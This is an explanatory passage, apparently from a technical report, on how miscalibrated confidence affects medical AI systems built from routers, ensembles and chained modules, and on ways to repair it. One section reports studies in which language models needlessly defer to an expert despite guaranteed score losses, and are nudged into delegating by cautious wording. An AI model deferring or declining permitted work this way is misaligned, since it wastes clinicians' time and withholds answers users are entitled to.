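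The strength of the disagreement between the model and the outside source cannot replace knowing $f$. One method that Pham Van and Tran tested gives the source more weight the more it changes the model's output. When the source was wrong, its average weight was 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if the model was also wrong, so the strength of the disagreement did not show which side was right.

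Settling a conflict between the model and an outside source requires the prior odds that the source is right rather than the model, and evidence about the particular case. Suppose the hospital's graph has been right three times as often as the model in past conflicts. For this patient, the model outputs drug A in all six attempts, which is six times as common when the model is right as when the graph is right. The odds in favour of the graph are then 3 × 1/6 = 0.5, so the model's answer is twice as likely to be right.

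Pham Van and Tran's system collects this kind of evidence by having the model state relevant facts from memory in six separate runs. A classifier then estimates each answer's chance of being right, and the system declines to answer if none is above 0.5. The classifier's training data had $f = 0.25$, so for any other value the system adjusts the odds of answers that come from the outside source:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{f/(1-f)}{0.25/0.75}$$

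An answer with a probability of 0.40 under the training conditions has a probability of 0.95 if the source is right 90% of the time. With the same evidence, the system would therefore decline in the first situation and follow the graph in the second.

The benchmark scored the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the true value of $f$, the system beat the best fixed method by about 26 points when a quarter of the graph contexts were right and by 21 when half were. The advantage disappeared as $f$ approached 1, because following the source is then the best policy. The system did badly where the model lacked knowledge of its own. On housing law questions, which the model alone got wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0, while the same model scored 11.4 when it simply read the supplied text.

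A hospital would have to estimate $f$ from its own past cases. The share of its guidelines that are correct would overestimate $f$, because a search can return a correct guideline that doesn't apply to the patient.

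## What goes wrong when confidence is miscalibrated?

Selection, weighting and referral all use confidence scores, so a wrong score can cause a wrong decision even when the modules' answers have not become less accurate. The harm depends on which other scores the system compares the wrong score with and how close the case is to the decision threshold.

### Capture

Suppose one module is right 70% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95, while another is right 85% of the time and always gives 0.80. A router that picks the module with the higher confidence will use the overconfident first module on every case, so the system will be right 70% of the time. Choosing between the modules at random would give 77.5%, and always using the second would give 85%.

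Capture happens when modules are overconfident to different degrees, so correcting the confidence scores of only one module can cause it. Suppose the weaker module gives a score of 0.90 and the better one 0.95. Both scores are too high, but the router still selects the better module. If the hospital then corrects only the better module's score, to 0.85, the router switches to the weaker module.

*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this way of choosing in a system where copies of one language model discuss a problem. Each copy proposes an answer with a confidence, and the most confident copy speaks next. The table compares this rule with picking one of the usable answers at random.

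| Model and questions | Average stated confidence | Share of answers right | AUROC | Right, picking the most confident | Right, picking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, mathematics | 79.0% | 51.8% | 0.72 | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, biology | 72.9% | 59.3% | 0.64 | 53.2% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 87.9% | 49.1% | 0.54 | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, mathematics | 83.9% | 49.1% | 0.44 | 36.2% | 47.4% |

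In the last row, the AUROC is below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. In the second row, confidence ranked the answers better than chance, but the rule still did worse than a random pick. The AUROC compares answers to different questions, so it can be high simply because the copies are more confident on easy questions, but a router has to choose between answers to the same question. On the mathematics problems, Jiang and colleagues also trained a router that reached an AUROC of 0.81, but it chose a right answer no more often than before. Its strongest signal was how many rounds the discussion had lasted, which is the same for every candidate answer.

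Copies of one model should be about equally overconfident, so modules from different suppliers could do worse than this.

Confident modules can dominate a system even if it has no router. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a language model discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds. The copies didn't state their probabilities, but those that started out more confident than the others usually had the most influence on the final answer. This often helped, since the more competent copies also tended to have more influence.

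Bause and colleagues also work out when following confidence is worse than using fixed weights. Let $p_m$ be the probability that module $m$ gives to the right answer, $w_m$ its weight and $\bar p$ the weighted average. The squared error of the blend is then

$$(1-\bar p)^2 = \sum_m w_m (1-p_m)^2 - \sum_m w_m (p_m-\bar p)^2$$

The second term is the benefit of averaging modules that disagree, and a router that selects a single module loses that benefit. Suppose that on every case one of two modules assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the other assigns it 0.3. The squared error is 0.01 for the better module, 0.49 for the worse one and 0.16 for a plain average of the two. A router has to pick the better module on about 69% of cases to match the average.

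### One error with two effects

If a module's weight depends on its confidence, an inflated score raises both the probability the module outputs and the weight given to it. Suppose the image model's 0.90 for the breathless patient should have been 0.70, while the other two modules still output 0.60 and 0.30.

| Way of combining | With 0.90 | With 0.70 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
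| Weights in proportion to confidence | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Weights in proportion to 1 − entropy | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Multiplied odds, even prior | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The third row uses the confidence measure from Bause and colleagues, which is one minus the entropy of the module's probabilities, scaled so that an even split gets zero. This measure is 0.53 for a probability of 0.90 but only 0.12 for 0.70. The inflated score therefore gives the image model 78% of the total weight instead of 45%, and the error in the result is larger than the original error of 0.20. Multiplying odds uses no explicit weights but has a similar effect, because a probability of 0.90 multiplies the odds by 9 and a probability of 0.70 by only 2.3.

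Whether the inflated score changes the treatment depends on the threshold. At an ordinary bleeding risk, the threshold is 0.20, and the patient gets the blood thinner with either score. At a high bleeding risk, the threshold is 0.75, so with multiplied odds the inflated score leads to treatment and the correct one does not. For this high-risk patient, at the true probability of 0.60, treating has an expected loss of 0.4 × 60 = 24, compared with 0.6 × 20 = 12 for not treating.

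### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose four modules are each right 80% of the time, and their scores average 0.80 but contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a router picks the answer with the highest score, that score will average about 0.85, because the highest scores tend to be those with errors that push them up. The selected answer is still right only 80% of the time. Comparing each module's average score with its accuracy would not reveal this overconfidence. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing this effect in 2006 as the "optimizer's curse".

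*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the overstatement, derived for choosing among proposed changes to an AI system. If the errors have no common bias, it is

$$(1-h)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $h$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the average of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For four modules, $\kappa_K$ is 1.03. In the example $h$ is zero, so the overstatement is 0.05. If the modules' true accuracies also varied with a standard deviation of 0.05, half the variance would be real and the overstatement would be 0.036.

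Selecting the answer with the highest confidence score can lead to overconfidence, and the effect grows with the number of candidates. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) had a model assign confidence scores to other models' answers. Of the individual answers scored between 80% and 90%, 92% were correct. When the system generated 32 answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, only 78% of the kept answers in that range were correct. Even after ordinary recalibration on individual answers, confidence in the best of 16 was still too high in 111 of 113 combinations of answering and scoring models.

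A referral threshold that is safe for individual answers may not be safe for answers selected from several. Zhuang and colleagues set thresholds meant to keep the error rate below 5%. When the system selected the best of 16 answers, the observed error rate exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 combinations.

### Errors that cancel in the average

A confidence score can match a module's average accuracy and still be wrong for every patient. Suppose a module gives every patient a score of 0.80. Three quarters of the patients belong to a group for which it is right 90% of the time, and it is right 50% of the time for the rest. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. Among 1,000 patients it makes 200 errors, 125 of them among the 250 patients in the smaller group. A system that refers cases with scores below 0.75 would refer none of these patients.

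Separate scores for each group would solve this, but often nobody has recorded the feature that distinguishes the groups. The Dresden image model's 80% detection rate also averages over unlike cases, since the model was much better at finding central clots than clots in the smallest branches.

*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) reports a test on synthetic patient data in which a model's predictions of illness had no detectable overall error. A search for local errors found that the predictions were too low for a third of the patient-years and too high for the rest. Black patients were over-represented in the third where risk was underestimated, so a hospital that rationed care by this score would tend to underserve them. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) reports that language models are also overconfident on some kinds of input and underconfident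 on others, which overall measures miss.

Correcting a model's average confidence can worsen its miscalibration on some cases. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was right on every case in most conditions, with an average confidence of 75% to 85%, so it was underconfident overall. But it was overconfident on moderate Alzheimer-type decline with conflicting information, where signs of depression compete with signs of dementia. Its accuracy there was 44% and its confidence 73%, though these figures are rough because the condition had only nine cases. Raising all the model's scores to correct the overall underconfidence would make it even more overconfident in this group.

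### When agreement proves little

If three independent modules are each wrong on a share $p$ of cases, a majority vote is wrong on

$$P_{\text{indep}} = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

At $p = 0.15$ this is 6%. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) approximates the effect of shared errors by moving this figure back towards $p$ in proportion to the correlation $r$ between the modules' errors:

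$$P_{\text{shared}} \approx P_{\text{indep}} + r\,(p - P_{\text{indep}})$$

With $r = 0.6$, the review's plausible worst case for models of the same family, the vote is wrong on 11.4% of cases. It removes about a quarter of the errors instead of three fifths.

Language models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas choosing randomly among the wrong options would give a third. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies. So although better models make fewer mistakes, a second model is less likely to expose those that remain.

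Suppose two models are each right on 80% of such questions. If their errors were independent and random, an answer they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. Now suppose both are wrong on 12% of the questions, instead of the 4% expected by chance, and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. They then agree on the right answer for 72% of the questions and on a wrong one for 7.2%, so an agreed answer is right 91% of the time. A system that assumed independence would estimate an error rate of one in 50 for agreed answers, when the actual rate is one in 11.

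Shared errors can be even more uniform in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, less than the best single model at 90.5%. (The vote also counts weak models as much as strong ones, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.)

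A likely reason that models from different companies make similar errors is that they are trained on much of the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests this explanation for the correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Those correlations overstate the problem, because even perfect forecasters would share some errors. If an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen, every forecaster who correctly gave 70% is off by 70 points in the same direction. Using different suppliers may help less than expected. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied language models that judge other models' answers, found similar dependence in 73 alternative panels with different prompts, model families and providers.

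Repeated answers from a single model are even weaker evidence. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers per question from a small open model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, 100 of 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong.

For the breathless patient, agreement between the language model and the knowledge graph is weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and the image model, because the image model learned from scans.

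### Errors passed from module to module

When one module's output is another's input, the second module's confidence score is usually valid only if the input is correct. Suppose an image model is right on 90% of scans. A language model then writes the diagnosis, which is right 95% of the time when the image model is right and 20% of the time when the image model is wrong. The diagnosis is right in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 87.5% of cases. A confidence score of 0.95 for the diagnosis would be too high, although it is the language model's accuracy when the scan result is correct.

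The report may also show no sign of the earlier mistake. *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs* (Feto, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) describes a chain in which a classifier chooses among 103 diseases using simulated blood-count curves. GPT-4o-mini receives the classifier's top three diseases and three retrieved reference entries, and writes a diagnosis that cites them. Another model, GPT-4o, graded 96 of these diagnoses from 1 to 5.

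| Grade | Classifier right (88 cases) | Classifier wrong (8 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability of the diagnosis | 4.15 | 3.13 |
| Clinical plausibility | 3.85 | 3.25 |
| Grounding in the cited sources | 3.60 | 3.63 |

The explanations were equally well grounded whether the classifier was right or wrong, so a doctor who checked only whether the cited sources supported the text would get no warning of an error. The classifier was wrong in only eight cases, so the true difference in grounding could be almost half a point in either direction, but the mechanism is plausible. If the image model wrongly reports a clot, a language model can quote the guideline on clots accurately and still recommend the wrong treatment.

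The chain also lost correct results. The classifier was right in 91.7% of cases, but the finished text mentioned the true disease in only 71.9%. Feto and colleagues found that the language model sometimes chose another disease that matched the retrieved text. The reference collection had only 19 entries for the 103 diseases, so it probably often had no entry for the right one.

Doctors can also pass on a model's errors. *Unanimously Wrong* cites a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, although the doctors had been trained to use AI and could choose whether to consult the model.

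### Missing inputs

A system should generally be less sure when part of its input is missing. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, tested this with classifiers that combine several kinds of input, on data such as faces, handwritten digits and descriptions of Android apps. They removed one input at a time and counted how often confidence rose. For two methods designed to cope with missing inputs, the rate ranged from 3% to 44% across five datasets. The input whose removal raised confidence varied from case to case, so giving one input less weight throughout would not solve the problem.

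But some of these rises are legitimate. Suppose the notes alone give the breathless patient an 80% chance of a clot, and the scan then shows none. With the Dresden model's detection and false-alarm rates, the chance falls to 45%, so the best answer is "no clot" with a confidence of 0.55. Removing the scan would change the answer to "clot" and correctly raise the confidence to 0.80, because the two sources disagree. More information should raise confidence on average, but not necessarily for every patient. The 3% to 44% is therefore an upper limit on the share of real faults. None of the data were medical, so the rate in a hospital could be quite different.

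### New patients and updated modules

A module's accuracy can fall on new patients while its confidence scores stay as high as before, and the fall rarely affects all modules equally. If a hospital installs a new scanner, the accuracy of a well-calibrated image model may drop from 90% to 70% while its confidence stays at 0.90. A system that picks the most confident module will then choose it over a language model that reads the notes with a correct confidence of 0.80, even though the language model is now more accurate. Recalibrating beforehand offers limited protection. Zhuang and colleagues fitted corrections that accounted for how the system selected its answers, but the scores were still overconfident by up to 6.1 points on new datasets.

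The router may also fail on new cases. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes routers trained on a set of general instructions, where the smallest model was the right choice 79% of the time. The routers learned to send nearly everything to that model. Their accuracy on similar instructions hid the problem, at 78.7% against 86.6% for an oracle, but on MedQA they got only 39.2% right, against about 83% for the oracle.

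An update can disrupt routing even when it improves a module. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) warns that a router becomes outdated when a supplier adds, removes or updates a model. For example, if a supplier replaced the distilled Qwen model with the version trained to state corrected confidence, average confidence on science questions would drop from 0.97 to 0.38, but accuracy would hardly change. A router with a fixed threshold of 0.8 would go from accepting most of the model's answers to rejecting most of them.

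### Modules that never get a case

If a router and its modules learn together, a small early lead can become permanent. The leading module gets more cases, learns more and gets still more cases, while the others hardly learn. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019) calls the start of training a chicken-and-egg problem. The router has no basis for choosing a module until the modules have learned something, but they can't specialise while it sends them cases at random.

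*Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (2026) traces one feedback loop, in which the router increasingly favours a single expert, to a part of the network that the router and experts share. Training adjusts this shared part to suit the leading expert, which also makes the router more likely to choose that expert. Giving the router the raw data instead breaks the loop. The router would still send every case to an expert that was better on every kind of input, but it would be right to do so. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that in large language models, an over-committed router leaves some experts unused, which shrinks the model's effective capacity.

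A hospital that buys finished modules avoids this form of starvation, but its router can still starve a module of evidence. Suppose the router uses the module with the best record so far and keeps records only for modules it uses. A module that is right 85% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting six or fewer of its first ten cases right. If its record is 60% and another module's settles at 70%, the router will never use the better module again, so that module's record will never improve. The hospital can avoid this by running all the modules on every patient, at a higher cost.

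Starvation can also come from near ties. The survey of routing describes routers that predict a score for each model and pick the highest. When the scores are almost equal, small prediction errors determine which model the router picks. As the budget grows, these routers increasingly choose the most expensive model, even when a cheaper one would do.

### Underconfidence and needless referral

When a module is underconfident, the system chooses less accurate modules over it and refers its cases to doctors who can add little. Suppose a module reports a confidence of 0.75 on 300 of a hospital's 1,000 daily cases but is right on 95% of those 300. With a referral threshold of 0.8, doctors review all 300. At ten minutes each, this takes 50 hours and finds at most 15 errors. If the hospital has time for only 100 reviews, these cases also take up time needed for others in which an error is more likely.

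Underconfidence can cause needless treatment too, because it pulls low probabilities up towards 0.5. If the true chance of a clot is 0.05 but the system gives 0.30, the estimate is above the ordinary threshold of 0.20, and the patient gets a blood thinner. The expected loss with the drug is 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, compared with 0.05 × 20 = 1 without it.

Low confidence is not the only reason a language model may refer cases it should answer itself. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models that could either answer a question or consult an expert. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, whoever gave it, but consulting carried a waiting penalty. At the highest penalty, at least 1.5 points, even a correct expert left the model with at most −0.5, so answering alone was always better. The models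 still consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases.

The models asked for help more often when they were less confident, but they barely responded to the penalty for waiting. With a small penalty of 0.1 points, Qwen3-32B asked for help on 83.9% of the tenth of questions it was most confident about. Poor arithmetic doesn't fully explain this. All seven models could nearly always pick the larger of two numbers, but when they had to work out the better action from the stated accuracies and penalties, they chose it only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. In a separate test with fixed answers, a program that compared the expected scores earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices.

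*Nudgeability* (2026) reports that switching the instructions from confident to doubtful language changed models' delegation rates by a median of 20.6 percentage points. The problems on which their decisions changed were only weakly related to the ones they could solve alone. A hospital that told a language model to be careful could therefore get many more referrals without catching many more errors. People can also manipulate confidence deliberately, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Forced Deferral* for cascades that pass uncertain cases to a stronger model.

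## Can miscalibrated confidence be repaired?

A hospital can't usually retrain a module it has bought, but it can recalibrate the module's scores by fitting a curve to cases with a confirmed answer. The two standard methods differ mainly in how flexible that curve is.

### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

*Temperature scaling* divides a module's raw scores $z$ by a single number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

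$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities towards an even split, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. The image model's 0.90 for the breathless patient comes from a lead of 2.2 in raw score. If answers given at 0.90 are right only 70% of the time, a temperature of 2.6 reduces the lead to 0.85 and the probability to 0.70. A program searches for the temperature that gives the highest probabilities to the correct answers in the labelled cases. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the search takes about ten steps and a fraction of a second.

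Temperature scaling can correct a module that is overconfident or underconfident to much the same degree everywhere, but not one that leans towards one answer, because a probability of 0.50 stays at 0.50 at any temperature. Suppose half the patients in a model's training data had a clot, but only one in ten does at the hospital using it. The model's 0.50 should then become 0.10, and its 0.90 should become 0.50. This requires subtracting a constant from the log-odds, which is a second number to fit alongside the temperature.

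*Isotonic regression*, which UCCI uses, fits a stepped curve that never falls as the score rises. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it assumes no other fixed shape. Suppose five answers, in order of rising confidence, were wrong, right, wrong, right and right, which we score as 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third values are out of order, so the method replaces each with their average, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

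This curve can correct a module that is overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident lower down. But it overfits badly when data are scarce. In the example, it assigns certainty to the top two answers based on only two cases. It also can't correct a score that ranks answers backwards, as Gemma 4's did on mathematics. Because the curve can never fall, the best fit is then roughly flat and gives every answer about the same probability.

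A beta curve, which has two adjustable numbers, is a compromise. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (2021) finds it more robust than flexible methods when there are few past cases, but warns that it can perform poorly at the extremes. A hospital that acts only on near-certain answers would be relying on the curve at one of those extremes.

### How many labelled cases?

There is no fixed minimum, but sampling error gives a rough one. If a module is right about 80% of the time, 250 labelled cases show this to within 5 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. Fifty cases show it only to within 11. Temperature scaling uses all its cases to fit one number, so about 250 may be enough for a module. Isotonic regression needs roughly that many for each step, or 2,500 for a curve with ten steps. (For the photo searches, Kotte had 22,500.)

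Separate curves for four patient groups raise the totals to 1,000 and 10,000. One confirmed diagnosis counts for every module that ran on the patient, so three modules don't need three times as many patients. Rare groups add the most to the number of diagnoses needed. If a group makes up 5% of patients, the hospital has to confirm about 5,000 diagnoses to get 250 from that group, unless it samples the group deliberately.

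### Calibrated modules, miscalibrated average

A combined score can be miscalibrated even when every module is perfectly calibrated. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients have a clot, and two perfectly calibrated modules with independent evidence each output either 0.80 or 0.20.

| Outputs | Patients | Patients with a clot | Share with a clot | Average of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.80 | 340 | 320 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
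| One of each | 320 | 160 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both 0.20 | 340 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

When both modules output 0.80, each output multiplies the even prior odds by 4, so the correct odds are 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Averaging the outputs gives only 0.80, which can change the treatment. A patient with a high bleeding risk and a decision threshold of 0.86 would not get the blood thinner based on the average, and the true expected loss would be 0.94 × 10 = 9.4. Treating would have an expected loss of 0.06 × 60 = 3.6.

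The problem isn't special to this example. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, provided that at least two of them have some weight. A short argument shows why. If a module's probability $p_m$ is calibrated, its covariance with the outcome $y$ equals its own variance. Averaging modules that differ smooths out some of their variation, so the average $\bar p$ varies too little:

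$$\text{Cov}(y, \bar p) = \sum_m w_m \,\text{Var}(p_m) \;>\; \text{Var}(\bar p)$$

The average is calibrated only if the two sides are equal, but in the table the left side is 0.090 and the right side is 0.061. The true probability is therefore 1.47 times as far from 0.50 as the average is, a distance of 0.44 instead of 0.30.

*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) proves a related result for groups of neural networks. The confidence of the networks' averaged prediction is never higher than the average of their individual confidences. So if confidence matches accuracy for both the individual networks and the averaged prediction, the averaged prediction can be no more accurate than the networks are on average. If the networks' confidence matches their accuracy and averaging does improve accuracy, the averaged prediction must be underconfident.

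Averaging can also hide overconfidence. Suppose both modules in the table are overconfident and output 0.94 and 0.06 instead of 0.80 and 0.20. Their average is 0.94 when they agree on a clot and 0.50 when they disagree, and both values are correct. Recalibrating both modules would therefore make the combined score worse. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) gives this effect as a reason why plain averages of overconfident forecasts have done well in practice.

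### Recalibrating the combined score

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to recalibrate the average itself, by passing it through a beta curve fitted to past outcomes. One such curve, with both of its adjustable numbers set to 3, is

$$p = 10\,\bar p^{\,3} - 15\,\bar p^{\,4} + 6\,\bar p^{\,5}$$

The recalibration curve turns 0.80 into 0.94 and 0.20 into 0.06, and leaves 0.50 unchanged, so it repairs the table almost perfectly. A hospital could also use temperature scaling or isotonic regression, but with any of these methods it should fit the curve to the score that the system finally uses. For a router that selects one module, that means the score after selection, because selecting the highest score inflates it.

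Recalibrating an average of module outputs can't recover information lost in the averaging. Suppose two modules give one patient probabilities of 0.60 and 0.60, and another patient 0.90 and 0.30. Both pairs average 0.60, so any curve applied to the average gives both patients the same probability. With independent evidence and an even prior, the correct probabilities are 0.69 and 0.79. A logistic regression on the modules' separate log-odds preserves the difference between the patients.

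Combining the evidence itself, instead of the modules' probabilities, would be better still. Gneiting and Ranjan call this the theoretically optimal strategy but accept that it is rarely possible, because of obstacles such as the amount of data and company confidentiality. A hospital with modules from competing suppliers faces both obstacles.

A recalibration curve fitted once also goes out of date. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, point out that such a curve corrects the average error over the fitting period, so it is wrong whenever the current error differs from that average. They instead adjust the curve after each new outcome. This improved the calibration of exchange rate and US inflation forecasts, and it improved accuracy mostly where the original forecasts had been badly calibrated. If the combined score is already nearly right, even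 the best curve can improve it only slightly, and a poor one makes it worse. Updating the curve also requires known outcomes, which in medicine can take weeks or never arrive.

### Patient groups

A separate curve for each patient group can correct errors that cancel out across the whole population. The aim is calibration within groups, which requires that, among patients of each group $g$ with score $s$, the module is right a share $s$ of the time:

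$$P(\text{right} \mid s, g) = s$$

With small groups, the repair adds noise of its own. If a module was right on 10 of 20 cases in a group, the group's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A common compromise is to borrow from the whole population. If the module is right on $k$ of the group's $n$ cases and on a share $q$ of all cases, the estimate is

$$\frac{k + m\,q}{n + m}$$

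where $m$ is the number of imaginary cases to add at the overall rate. With $k = 10$, $n = 20$, $q = 0.80$ and $m = 20$, this gives 0.65. If the group's true accuracy is 50%, the score is still 15 points too high. With 100 right out of 200, the estimate would be 0.53. Borrowing therefore protects small groups from wild estimates by leaving part of the original error in place, and a small group that really is different gets the least help.

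There are also too many combinations of features to fit a calibration curve for each. A hospital can calibrate for each feature separately, but a score that is right for women overall and for smokers overall can still be wrong for women who smoke. The hospital cannot fit a curve at all for a group whose defining feature nobody has recorded.

### Conformal risk control

For referral, a system doesn't need a calibrated probability for every case, only a threshold that lets few errors through. Conformal risk control sets such a threshold directly on the raw score. Suppose the hospital has $n$ labelled cases and wants the system to accept a wrong answer on at most a share $\alpha$ of new cases. It accepts as many answers as it can, in order of confidence, as long as

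$$\frac{\text{accepted errors} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

With 500 cases and a limit of 5%, this allows 24 accepted errors. The added 1 covers the chance that the next case is also an error. The guarantee doesn't depend on what the score means or how well it ranks answers. A bad score only makes the system refer more cases.

*RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies the idea to a cascade of four language models for finance, legal and customer-service tasks. The most expensive model costs about 800 times as much as the cheapest. A router picks the first model, and the system escalates an answer if its uncertainty, one minus the average token probability, exceeds a threshold. *RouteNLP* sets each threshold with 500 labelled examples per task and model, and states a guarantee that the system will accept a substandard answer at most 5% of the time.

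The published rule doesn't provide that guarantee. It puts the threshold at about the 95th percentile of uncertainty among the *right* answers, which only ensures that the system needlessly escalates about 5% of them. Suppose 400 of the 500 answers were right. If uncertainty were unrelated to correctness, the system would accept 95 of the 100 wrong answers, or 19% of all cases. If the score flagged 80 of the wrong answers, the system would accept 20, or 4% of all cases. The paper's low reported error rates must therefore come from good models and a useful score.

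| Labelled cases | Measured rate of violations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.2% | 3.4% to 14.4% |
| 250 | 5.8% | 3.4% to 9.6% |
| 500 | 4.2% | 2.5% to 6.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 2.7% to 5.5% |

Even the correct rule guarantees only an average over all cases, which matters in a hospital. A system that accepts wrong answers for 50 of 1,000 patients meets a 5% limit, even if all 50 belong to a group of 100. The limit is also a share of all cases, not just the ones the system answers. If it answers 40% of cases and refers the rest, a 5% limit allows one in eight of its answers to be wrong.

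New cases must also resemble the labelled ones closely enough that any case, new or labelled, could equally well have come last. When Guo and colleagues tested RouteNLP on queries from a different domain, violations rose to 8.1%. In an eight-week pilot with about 5,000 customer-service queries a day, weekly recalibration kept them at 4.8%.

Finally, the guarantee can fail once a router selects among modules. Suppose three modules each have a threshold that limits accepted errors to 5% of all patients. If they err on different patients, and the router selects whichever module is confidently wrong, the system can accept errors on up to 15% of patients. Each module still meets its own limit, but the router passes on a biased selection of their answers. The remedy is to freeze the router and the modules, run the whole system on fresh labelled cases, and use the results to set one threshold for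 its final output. Any later change to the router requires a new threshold.

Guo and colleagues are cautious about high-stakes use. Experts who audited 500 pilot responses found 2.6% unacceptable, up from 1.8%. They advise that, without a human check of every answer, the system is of limited benefit where more than 3% unacceptable responses would be intolerable.

### Penalties during training

Developers who control the training can try to prevent bad confidence scores instead of correcting them afterwards. Ma and colleagues, who counted how often a classifier's confidence rises when one of its inputs is removed, add a penalty for such rises. If the classifier has confidence $c_{\text{all}}$ with all its inputs and $c_{\text{fewer}}$ with one removed, the penalty is

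$$\max(0,\; c_{\text{fewer}} - c_{\text{all}})$$

The penalty made these rises less common in all ten reported tests of two methods for handling missing inputs. With one method, the rate fell from 39% to 8% on Android apps but only from 34% to 30% on handwritten digits. The penalty also made the classifiers more robust. When heavy noise corrupted one of the inputs in a bird-recognition test, accuracy was 81% with the penalty and 71% without it.

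The method targets a classifier that relies too much on one input, but it also penalises legitimate rises in confidence when an input is removed. If the notes suggest a clot and the scan shows none, the classifier can reasonably be more confident with the notes alone than with both. Penalising this trains it to be more confident in its answer than the conflicting evidence justifies, or less confident when it has only the notes.

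*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same penalty. It compares the combined confidence with that of a separate classifier for each input. The paper found that the combined confidence fell below a single input's more often when the answer was wrong. Training away this drop seems odd because it is a useful warning, but the paper responds that the model can also avoid the penalty by lowering the confidence of the unreliable input's classifier.

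The study also adds artificial failures to the training data by swapping parts of the internal features of two inputs and teaching the model to be unsure about the result. On a set of short videos of human actions, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.883 to 0.903 with the penalty alone, 0.906 with the swaps alone and 0.920 with both. Recalibration can't improve ranking in this way. However, the study doesn't report calibration error, so a router that compares this model's scores with another module's would still have to recalibrate them. Most of the tests used video, and none used medical data.

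### CalibSFT

Stated confidence needs a different repair because language models use so few values. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for stating well-calibrated confidence, but the model learns only from the values it tries. Wang and colleagues, who measured this narrow range, show that the training update for each value is proportional to how often the model states it. Training therefore barely reinforces a value that the model almost never states, even if that value is the right one.

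Their method, CalibSFT, spreads out the model's confidence before reinforcement learning starts:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a program marks the answers. Each answer gets a target confidence, which is the average of the question's success rate and the answer's own mark (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the targets are 0.80 for the right ones and 0.30 for the wrong ones. Across all 50, they average 0.60, the true success rate.
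2. The method picks equally many answers for each target value. Otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
3. The model learns to state the target confidence for all the selected answers, but to imitate the reasoning only of the right ones.

Wang and colleagues used 4,828 mathematics questions to test the effect on routing. A small model, Qwen3-8B, kept the answers it was confident in and deferred the other questions to a stronger model. They chose each confidence threshold so that the system would lose at most 1% or 2% in accuracy compared with deferring every question. The table shows the share of questions deferred for four kinds of reinforcement learning, with and without CalibSFT first.

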